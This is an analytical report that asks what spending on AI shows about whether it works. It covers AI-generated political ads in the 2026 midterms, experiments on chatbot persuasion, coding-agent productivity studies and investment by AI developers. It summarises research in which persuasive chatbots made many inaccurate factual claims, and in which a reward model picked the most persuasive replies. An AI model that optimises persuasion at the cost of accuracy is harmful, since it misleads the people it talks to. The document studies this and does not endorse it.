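Low returns across an industry are weak evidence that a technology doesn't work, because rivals' gains often cancel out. Suppose an observer thinks a type of ad has a 50% chance of working, and that industry profits would stay flat 90% of the time if it didn't work and 60% of the time if it did. On these invented figures, flat profits should lower the observer's estimate only to 40%. A large experiment at one firm could be much more informative. Suppose it had a 95% chance of showing no effect if the ads were useless and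 a 5% chance if they worked. Finding no effect would then lower the estimate from 50% to 5%.

A buyer whose rivals can't respond also provides better evidence of whether a technology works than the industry as a whole does. Wesley Hartmann and Daniel Klapper studied Super Bowl ads for beer and soft drinks, using differences in viewership across 56 American television markets, as Augusta Free Press reports. The brewer Anheuser-Busch had held exclusive rights to national beer ads during the game for more than 20 years. The researchers estimated that its Budweiser ads brought in an extra $96 million and earned a return of 172%, according to Stanford University (2015). When two major soft drink brands both advertised, they made no extra profit to offset the cost. Beer and soft drinks differ in other ways, so rivalry may not explain the whole gap, but the soft drink result alone would have understated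 what a Super Bowl ad can do.

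## What spending on AI persuasion shows

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. An observer might take this as evidence for any of three claims:

- AI makes political messages cheaper to produce.
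- Messages made with AI persuade people better than messages made by humans.
- AI can change beliefs on a dangerous scale.

One of these can be true without the others. An AI video that is slightly worse than a professional one may still be a bargain if it costs a hundredth as much. AI could also write better slogans than any consultant and still change hardly any votes, because slogans may have little effect no matter who writes them.

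### What the $187 million bought

Most of the reported spending on AI political ads probably paid for showing the ads rather than making them. For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for ads that AI tools had generated or enhanced and added up estimates of what sponsors spent running each one on television and online. By 4 September it had found 164 ads and estimated that sponsors had spent just under $80 million running them, or nearly $490,000 per ad. The group calls this an undercount because federal law does not require campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

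Suppose a campaign buys $500,000 of airtime for one ad, which would cost $25,000 to make with a film crew or $1,000 with AI tools (all three figures are invented). If the campaign uses AI, a tracker will record $500,000 of spending on AI ads, although the campaign paid only $1,000 for AI. Using AI cuts the campaign's total cost by 4.6%, from $525,000 to $501,000. If persuasion rises in proportion to airtime, the AI ad is the better buy even if it is 4% less persuasive than the film crew's. An informed campaign's choice of the AI ad would therefore show only that it was not much less persuasive.

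The rapid growth is also less informative than it looks. A 3,000-fold increase to $187 million implies that campaigns spent only about $62,000 on AI ads in 2024, so almost any real adoption would have produced a huge ratio. Growth within 2026 is hard to interpret because campaigns buy more ads of every kind as an election approaches. The Wesleyan Media Project's count of spending on AI ads rose from $19.7 million in late May to $80 million in early September, and then to at least $137 million by mid-October, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) puts the May total for all ads in races for Congress and governor at nearly $2 billion. AI ads made up about 1% of that. In less than three weeks of September, Senate ads alone cost almost $500 million, according to the project's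 *2026 elections* (2026) page.

Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads in Deck's figure. If AI ads had a large and obvious advantage, Democrats would have had good reason to copy them. Democrats may have run fewer because the ads offered little advantage, but they may also have missed an opportunity or expected their own voters to object. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that more than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, but that growing evidence suggests AI ads can backfire. Many viewers may not have known the videos were made with AI, though. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

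Campaigns also get poor feedback on whether their ads work. By late June, AI ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times, according to PolitiFact. A campaign can raise that number by paying for more views, whether or not the ads persuade anyone. The election provides only one result, which also depends on the candidates, the economy and what the other side did.

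The spending is only weak evidence that AI ads are more persuasive, as the likelihood ratio from the start of the report shows. Suppose campaigns would have spent this much 90% of the time if AI ads were both cheaper and more persuasive, and 85% of the time if they were only cheaper. The ratio is then about 1.06, so an observer who thought there was a 30% chance that AI ads were more persuasive should raise that to about 31%. These figures are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 whenever low cost is enough to explain the spending.

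### Whether AI messages beat human ones

Researchers can test AI's persuasive power directly by comparing its messages with human ones. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between commercial ads made by AI and by human experts. When 400 people saw ads tailored to personality traits, they chose the AI version 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. In a second study, 800 people saw ads that used four standard persuasion techniques, such as appealing to authority or to what other people do, and chose the AI version 59.1% of the time. Participants were less likely to choose an ad when they correctly identified it as AI-made, but the AI ads still came out ahead.

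These results are good evidence that AI can match professional copywriters at a tiny fraction of the cost. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because someone can prefer one of two ads and still buy neither product. Meguellati and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on political and social issues. In one, messages by the AI model GPT-4 did about as well as those by campaign professionals. In another, GPT-4 had some personal details about the people it debated and was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two-thirds of trials.

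Results from surveys may not carry over to a real social media feed. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a conference paper from 2026, ran AI-written ads for a newspaper article on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. They tested four audiences (women, men, young adults and older adults), and each saw five versions of the ad:

- a picture with no text
- a general AI-written message
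- three AI-written messages tailored to the audience's style, its interests, or the parts of the article it might like

The tailored messages did not reliably attract more likes, comments and other engagement than the general one. Among women and men, the picture alone did about as well as the versions with text. It drew engagement from 26% of the women who saw it, compared with 21–27% for the versions with text, and from 21% of the men, compared with 20–24%. Older adults engaged less with the message written in their supposed style (14%) than with the general one (19%).

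The researchers also surveyed 800 people from the same four groups. Men, women and young adults said they preferred the general message, but it had no advantage on Meta. Older adults thought people like them would prefer the message in their supposed style, but it was the only version that significantly reduced older adults' engagement.

An advertiser who looked at Meta's own figures might still keep paying for tailored ads. In most groups, the tailored versions cost less per interaction, and Meta's software rated them more likely to win. The tailoring also changed who saw the ads, and the wording seems to have influenced Meta's delivery system more reliably than it influenced readers. When the researchers left the audience open, men made up 63% of the people who saw the picture alone, but 54% of those who saw the message written in a style for women.

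This test is limited because it had no human-written ads for comparison, the topic was not political, and a person can like an ad without changing any belief. Meta also chose which users within each group saw the ad, so the test was not a true randomised experiment.

### How far a conversation can move opinions

Most of the campaign ads were videos or images. A chatbot can also answer objections, which may make it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test so far, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group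 that had no such conversation.

The version of OpenAI's GPT-4o released in March 2025 moved people by an average of 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points, and Grok-3, from the company xAI, by 9.1. A 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people by 6 or 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more.

These points are not the percentage of people who changed sides. If everyone moved from 40 to 50 on the scale, the average effect would be 10 points, but nobody would have moved past the middle. The average would also be 10 points if one person in ten went from 0 to 100 and the rest stayed put.

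The effect also faded, but some of it lasted. When the researchers contacted participants a month after a single short conversation with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the initial change remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then examined what made some chatbots more persuasive than others. *Post-training*, the further training a model receives after learning from its main body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%.

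| Change to the chatbot | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used in initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 points |
| A system that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 points |
| The same system, added to companies' own chatbots | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 points |
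| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 points |

The reply-picking system is a *reward model*, trained to predict how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. With the reward model, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

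The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but many of those claims were false. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, or 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. They also estimated that it would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made fewer than one inaccurate claim per conversation.

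The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that makes many claims may simply get more of them wrong.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots affected voters' choice of candidate before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

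These experiments show that chatbots can change people's stated opinions, which advertising budgets cannot show. If chatbots couldn't do this, experiments on tens of thousands of people would almost never find effects this large. The experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

### When the audience can look away

To show that AI can change beliefs on a dangerous scale, however, researchers would need evidence about people who were not in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who take online surveys for money. According to the 2025 draft of the study, participants first had to pass a writing test, and fewer than 4% dropped out after being assigned to a group. Participants earned their fee after two exchanges with the chatbot, and most continued, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But they had already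 set aside the time and agreed to discuss whatever came up.

A voter looking at a phone has made no such agreement. For a chatbot that a campaign offers to the public, a rough estimate of the effect is

average change across the audience = share who talk to it × change among those who talk × share of the change that lasts

Suppose a campaign advertises its chatbot to a million voters and 1% of them have a proper conversation with it. The chatbot moves those people by 10 points, and 40% of the change lasts a month. After a month, the average change across the million voters is 0.01 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.04 points. If everyone had talked to the chatbot, as in a paid study, it would be 4 points. The 1% is invented, but Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would sustain demanding political conversations outside a survey.

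The people who do talk to a chatbot may also be unusual. Supporters are more likely to try their own candidate's, and they have less room to change their minds. A few curious opponents could be easier to persuade than average, but the campaign would still have to find them and keep their attention.

Field experiments on ordinary campaigning show how hard it is to change people's votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 such experiments on methods such as leaflets, phone calls and home visits. Its best estimate of how much these methods changed Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

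Even people who watch political ads seldom change their minds much. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Watching an ad changed how favourably people rated a candidate by about 0.05 points on average on a five-point scale. An AI ad that was 20% more persuasive would change the rating by 0.06 points, so AI could make better ads than humans do and still have little effect.

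In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott and colleagues tested the combined effect of many ads by removing political ads from the feeds of a random group of users for six weeks before the vote. They detected no effect on users' knowledge, their opinions of the candidates or whether they voted. But they removed both sides' ads, so they could have missed effects that cancelled out, as in the earlier two-firm example.

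The chatbot studies probably found larger effects partly because people knew less about many of the issues than about a presidential candidate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Broockman and Kalla, which found that voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know little about. A chatbot might therefore be more useful in a local election or a referendum on an obscure subject than in a presidential election.

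Campaigns can still have good reason to pay for tiny effects. Suppose it costs five cents to show an ad to one voter, and a campaign in a close race would pay $100 for an extra vote. The ad breaks even if it wins one extra vote for every 2,000 people who see it. A well-informed campaign might therefore buy such ads for years, and an observer could conclude only that they won at least one extra vote per 2,000 viewers. An effect of that size could decide a close election, but it would be poor evidence that AI can control what a population believes.

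### Governments that buy influence

Governments also pay to influence people abroad, and they may know even less about what effect their spending has. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts on social media. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI researcher Beth Barnes cites a report that Russia spent $1.25 million a month on the agency's campaigns during the 2016 US election. The sum seemed very small to her, and she was unsure how large the effects had been.

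In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) compared which of the agency's posts American survey participants could have seen with how their answers changed during the 2016 campaign. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, political polarisation or voting. The study was not an experiment and covered only one platform, so it can't rule out a small effect. But it gives no reason to think the agency's budget reflected success in changing minds.

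An agency can report followers, shares and comments to its sponsor. These figures are much easier to collect than evidence of changed beliefs, but they can mislead. Barnes describes a leaked report on *troll farms*, groups, some of them linked to the Internet Research Agency, that run large numbers of deceptive accounts. According to the report, most of the people behind them wanted money and posted whatever attracted the most engagement. Such a business could last for years without persuading anyone, because its income depends on attention.

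Contractors have an even stronger reason to exaggerate. If a firm works only for candidates who already lead in the polls, and eight of its ten clients win, it can advertise an 80% success rate without having changed a vote. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica became famous for its claims about *microtargeting*, or tailoring political messages to individuals, in the 2016 US election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union. In the chatbot experiments, this kind of tailoring added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. That makes claims of great success from tailoring alone less believable, though it doesn't show what Cambridge Analytica achieved.

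A government's failure to buy AI tools is also weak evidence that they don't work. Barnes cites a study of 2016 data that found China was not using automation in its propaganda, even though Chinese officials and workers were writing hundreds of millions of social media posts. That finding reflected what software could do then and what officials chose to use, so it would have been a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots would be nine years later.

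### The incentive to build better persuaders

Barnes instead uses advertising budgets to argue that anyone who built a much more persuasive AI system could expect plenty of customers. Businesses spent about $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020. The argument doesn't depend on current ads working, since a firm that has wasted money on weak ads for years may be especially keen to buy something better.

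A small part of that money would pay for serious research. Barnes considers what a developer could do with $100 million, or 1/4,000 of the 2020 total. Paying people $20 an hour to chat with an AI system and then report their opinions would produce 30 million ten-minute conversations for training it. Developers can collect this feedback quickly, which makes persuasion well suited to current training methods.

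The reward model in the chatbot experiments is a small version of this idea. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations, which would have cost about $188,000 at the rate Barnes assumes. That is roughly a thousandth of what campaigns spent promoting AI ads in 2026, yet the reward model made open models noticeably more persuasive. A group could therefore make real progress without spending enough for outsiders to notice.

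Barnes also gives reasons to doubt that demand will lead to powerful persuasion. Few organisations are good at developing new AI methods, and an industry doesn't become good at it just by being large. The pharmaceutical industry is very large, but the AI company DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training an AI system to change beliefs permanently is also harder than training it to change what people say right after a conversation. And Barnes expects evolution to have made people fairly hard to manipulate in short conversations with strangers they have no reason to trust, because being easy to manipulate would have harmed our ancestors.

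She is more concerned about AI systems that people spend months with, such as companions and assistants, which could have as much influence as an opinionated and charismatic spouse. In 2021 she gave a 30% chance that such a companion would be possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and the same chance for an assistant that people trusted more than their friends. She called these numbers "very made-up".

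If she is right to focus on long relationships, campaign budgets are the wrong place to look for evidence. The main obstacle for a campaign's chatbot is getting people to start a conversation, and someone who already talks to an AI assistant every day doesn't need an ad to do that. But people pay for assistants to help with work or organise their lives, so their subscriptions don't show how far those assistants could change their opinions.

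## What spending on AI automation shows

A firm that pays for an AI tool to write code or handle paperwork hopes to get more work done for less money. For that to happen, the tool has to be able to do the task, its users have to produce more, the extra work has to become something customers use, and the firm has to keep some of the benefit as profit. So far, researchers have measured very large gains in what the tools can do, but gains in profit are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where nearly every step leaves a record.

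### From test tasks to real ones

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

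The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

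The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and much paid work doesn't have them. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, which takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models came much closer than those of a year earlier.

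OpenAI's researchers give real work to *coding agents*, AI systems that carry out programming tasks in many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

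OpenAI's agents therefore fail more than half the time on real tasks much shorter than 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Its estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. Those ratios depend on converting one set of test scores into another, and some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible. But the gap is so large that a buyer who relied on test results alone would expect too much.

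The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, the rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they instead delegated harder tasks, the rise would understate the agents' improvement.

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using. If a researcher can explain a three-hour task to an agent and check the result in half an hour, delegating it saves time on average when the agent succeeds more than one time in six, ignoring the agent's price. Heavy use of agents is therefore poor evidence that they are reliable.

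### Why $2,400 a day is not a purchase

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports similarly rapid growth.

At $2,400 per researcher per day, agent use comes to $600,000 a year over 250 working days. OpenAI calculates these figures from the prices it charges outside customers, and The Rundown AI points out that they don't show what the company pays to run the agents. OpenAI's continued spending suggests only that the agents are worth at least what it actually pays. If that were a fifth of the list price, the minimum benefit would be $120,000 a year per researcher.

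The researchers who start the agents don't pay the bill either. Spending can also rise without any more useful work, for example if researchers switch to a more expensive model. In a September post, OpenAI estimated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. That measures how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a failed task count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

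OpenAI still gives something up for this use, because the chips that run agents could be running experiments or serving customers. Managers who allow it presumably think the agents are worth having. Researchers seem to agree. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best agents. But nobody had to give up either, so the answers show what researchers believe about the agents, not what the agents achieve.

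### More code than products

The extra code that AI produces may not reach anyone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of *commits*, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

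The gains were much smaller further along, as MIT Sloan reports in its summary of the study:

| Stage | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code | up to +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Software releases | +30% |
| Downloads and user reviews in app stores | no matching rise |

Demirer and colleagues think that people are the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and release it. The researchers put the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. That is low, so more of one helps little without more of the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, giving both kinds of effort equal weight for simplicity, is

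output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI's contribution and *H* is the human one, and both start at 1. If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. If *A* became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. A firm in this position would gain almost nothing from an even faster coding tool until its people could check and release more software.

Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. These measures don't capture everything AI might improve. A firm may use AI to fix faults in an existing product or to build tools for its own staff, and neither would appear in an app store as a new app.

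### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within 12 months by using AI. The officer would measure progress by the average number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

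Output per developer barely changed when the order went out, but in the tenth month it was nearly double its earlier level. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After adjusting for company-wide changes from month to month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They are confident that AI use caused a gain but less sure of its size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

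A simple comparison between users and non-users would have been misleading because the early adopters were already producing far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used the tools, much as the people a firm targets with ads are already more likely to buy. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own past. This method can still mislead over short periods. They cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. But an engineer with a lot of code to write will probably use more AI that week and submit more changes, even if the AI saves no time.

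The engineers had a numerical target, but they do not appear to have padded the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The added pull requests were larger, and more of them introduced features or fixed bugs. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes.

The burden fell on code reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and more and more reviewers approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review. The rate at which changes were reversed stayed flat, which suggests little immediate harm, but it would not reveal a slower problem, such as engineers no longer understanding the code they maintain.

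Most companies would probably gain less from the tools than this one, which put no limit on what staff could spend on them. He et al. treat its gains as an upper bound. The gains were concentrated in newer parts of the code and barely present in the oldest.

The order was weak evidence that the tools worked. In July 2025 an outsider could have seen an executive committed to AI and a company paying for as much of it as staff wanted, but hardly any change in output. From this, the outsider could have learned what the executive expected. Some employers have gone further. He and colleagues note that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Where people can lose their jobs for refusing a tool, high use is very weak evidence that it helps them.

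### Why users' impressions are weak evidence

A manager who can't measure a tool's effect may ask the people who use it, but their estimates can be wrong. In a 2025 METR study, sixteen experienced developers worked on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

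The developers would have taken 119 minutes with AI on a task that takes 100 minutes without it, and believed they had saved 20. If people report a 20% saving even when a tool slows them down, a similar report about another tool is weak evidence that it saves time. People may misjudge this because writing less code feels like progress, while the minutes spent reading and correcting the AI's work are easy to forget.

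METR's trial found the slowdown with the tools of early 2025, and the same trial would not necessarily find it today. Even then, other randomised trials found that developers completed tasks 21–56% faster with AI, as He and colleagues note. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that METR's trial studied experienced developers working in familiar code, where people need the least help.

When METR ran a follow-up with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. This probably made the measured benefit too small. METR has also tried other methods, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

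Like continued spending, the developers' reluctance is evidence that they valued the tools. But people may value a tool because it makes their work less tedious, so an employer who pays for it to save time can't tell from their enthusiasm whether it does.

### Looking for the gains in company profits

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for signs of AI's effect in the accounts of large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They used an AI model to score what each firm said about AI in its annual report to regulators, on a scale from 1 (no current use) to 5 (central to the firm's strategy and finances). American law prohibits false or misleading statements in these reports, so they should contain less exaggeration than press releases. In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and 10% scored 4, compared with 5% for the two groups combined in 2022.

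Firms with the highest scores had higher profit margins, but the relationship was a *J-curve*, in which profits are lower at first and higher once adoption is extensive. Revenue per employee, the researchers' measure of productivity, was not significantly related to AI use.

Yu and colleagues say that these results are descriptive and don't estimate AI's effects, with good reason. Profitable firms can more easily afford to experiment. The scale also gives its top marks to firms that call AI central to their finances, which partly builds the result into the measure. About two-thirds of the firms scoring 4 or 5 were technology companies, some of which sell AI or the chips that run it. Their margins may come from other firms' spending on AI rather than from their own use of it.

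Surveys of ordinary businesses mostly ask whether they use AI. Yu and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey from April 2026 in which 19.8% of firms said they had used it in the previous two weeks. In such a figure, a shop that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI.

### Explaining high spending and little visible profit

If firms are paying for AI and profits hardly move, the tools may not do much. In that case, output should stay flat as people use them more, and randomised trials should find no savings. But the evidence now suggests that AI does help with coding. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied produced more as they used AI more, and the increases in the GitHub data are too large to explain easily by chance. We can't tell from results for programmers whether AI also helps people in other jobs, such as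 insurance clerks.

The gains may instead be slow to arrive because firms have to reorganise first. Computers are the usual precedent. Research shows that the large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also changed how people worked, taught them new skills and let more of them make decisions. If AI is similar, early adopters should do worse before they do better, returns should grow with experience, and firms that have already modernised should adopt it first.

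Some evidence fits each of these predictions. Profit margins among large firms follow a J-curve. The software company's gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and the release of stronger models did not clearly increase them, which suggests that learning mattered. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) studied whether firms that had adapted to remote work found AI easier to adopt, using differences in how strongly local competition for workers pushed firms to offer remote jobs. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's job adverts that were for remote jobs in 2021–2022 raised the share mentioning generative AI two years later by 0.4 points. He suggests that remote work had already made these firms invest in data systems and technical staff. His results don't show that the firms profited from adopting AI.

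People can also use promises of later gains to defend a useless purchase, as marketing staff did with failed ads. A firm that expects a delay can guard against this by deciding beforehand what should improve first, and by when. The software company had such a test, with a target anyone could check and a 12-month deadline.

Another possibility is that customers get the benefit, as in the earlier example of the bakeries that all bought better ovens. If so, prices should fall or products improve, and firms that don't use AI should lose business. The app store data offer little support for this, because people didn't use more software in total, though they might be using better software or paying less for it.

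Finally, AI may be raising profits by amounts we can't detect in company accounts. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* reports that firms often get uncertain or incomplete answers when they try to measure the return, partly because it takes time to appear in their income. Even without a delay, noise would make the return hard to see. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median profit margin is 11%, and the middle half range from 6% to 18%. If AI cut a typical firm's costs by 1%, its margin would rise by only about 0.9 percentage points.

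Leaving aside a few extreme firms, the spread of margins implies a standard deviation of about 9 points, ten times the effect. By the formula from the advertising experiments, an expected t-statistic of 3 would then require a randomised trial with about 1,800 firms in each group, but the S&P 500 has only about 500 firms in total. Comparing each firm with its own past would help, but margins also change with interest rates, wages and the price of materials. If this explanation is right, careful tests inside firms should find savings that don't appear in the firms' accounts.

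Several of these explanations can be true at once. For software, the evidence best fits a real gain that shrinks where people have to check and release the work, and is hidden by noise in the accounts.

### Whose renewals carry weight

Firms that buy automation can check whether it works much more easily than advertisers can. A programmer can run a piece of code within minutes and find out whether it works, and a firm can time the same kind of task with and without the tool. Advertisers cannot see which sales would have happened without the ad. If people see results quickly and can stop paying, a useless automation tool should lose customers sooner than useless advertising does.

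Inspection has limits, however. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and caught an invalid calculation that had passed its numerical tests. Someone without the physicist's training would have had good reason to accept the code. A user can also see that code works without knowing how long it would have taken to write by hand, which the developers in METR's study misjudged.

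Spending is also more informative when the user pays. Staff with an unlimited budget will use a tool whenever it seems worth the effort, even if it costs their employer more than it saves. Their heavy use suggests that the tool does something, but not that it is worth its price. A freelance programmer who charges by the job and pays for her own subscription has to consider both what the tool does and what it costs, and she sees each month how many jobs she finished.

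Suppose, using invented figures, that freelancers keep paying for a tool 90% of the time when it is worth its price and 30% of the time when it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. Employees who are told to use the tool keep using it 95% of the time when it is worth its price and 85% of the time when it is not, a ratio of about 1.1. An observer who starts out 30% confident that the tool is worth its price should become 56% confident after seeing a freelancer renew, but only 32% confident after seeing an employee keep using it.

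## What investment by AI developers shows

Customers pay for AI tools that already exist, but developers and their investors also pay for future ones. That part of their spending is evidence of what they expect rather than what they have seen. A freelancer deciding whether to renew her coding tool can look back at what it did for her last month, but a company building a data centre for AI models that don't exist yet has no such record.

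### Investment as an implicit forecast

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat this investment as an implicit forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They use the term mainly for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Firms that spend as though something that valuable is coming presumably think it might be.

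The review puts spending on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. The largest earlier wave of AI investment came in the 1980s. Its most ambitious project, Cyc, tried to write down everyday knowledge in a form computers could use, and received about $500 million over a decade. Sarma and colleagues argue that "skin in the game" on the present scale sets this boom apart from earlier ones. Unlike someone answering a survey about AGI, a firm can lose billions if it is wrong and builds too many data centres.

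The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets four giant companies against one project. The 1980s boom also included many start-ups and government programmes, and counting them would narrow the gap, though probably not close it. The present figure has also grown. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the same four firms expect $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, and that their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. That total includes things like Amazon's warehouses, so not all of it is investment in AI.

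Sarma and colleagues have three reservations about reading the spending as a forecast. The firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, so an observer who counts both may be counting one opinion twice. Firms may also spend because they fear a competitor getting there first, like the two advertisers that each had to match the other. Finally, a few very rich companies hold much of the capital and have few other investments that look as attractive, so the total may partly reflect how much money they have. The total also comes from four boards of directors who watch each other closely, so it is much weaker evidence than the same sum from thousands of separate investors.

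Some of the money goes towards serving today's customers rather than betting on AGI. A firm with customers waiting has reason to build a data centre whatever it thinks about the next decade. Spending plans can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs about AI. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

### What a bet reveals

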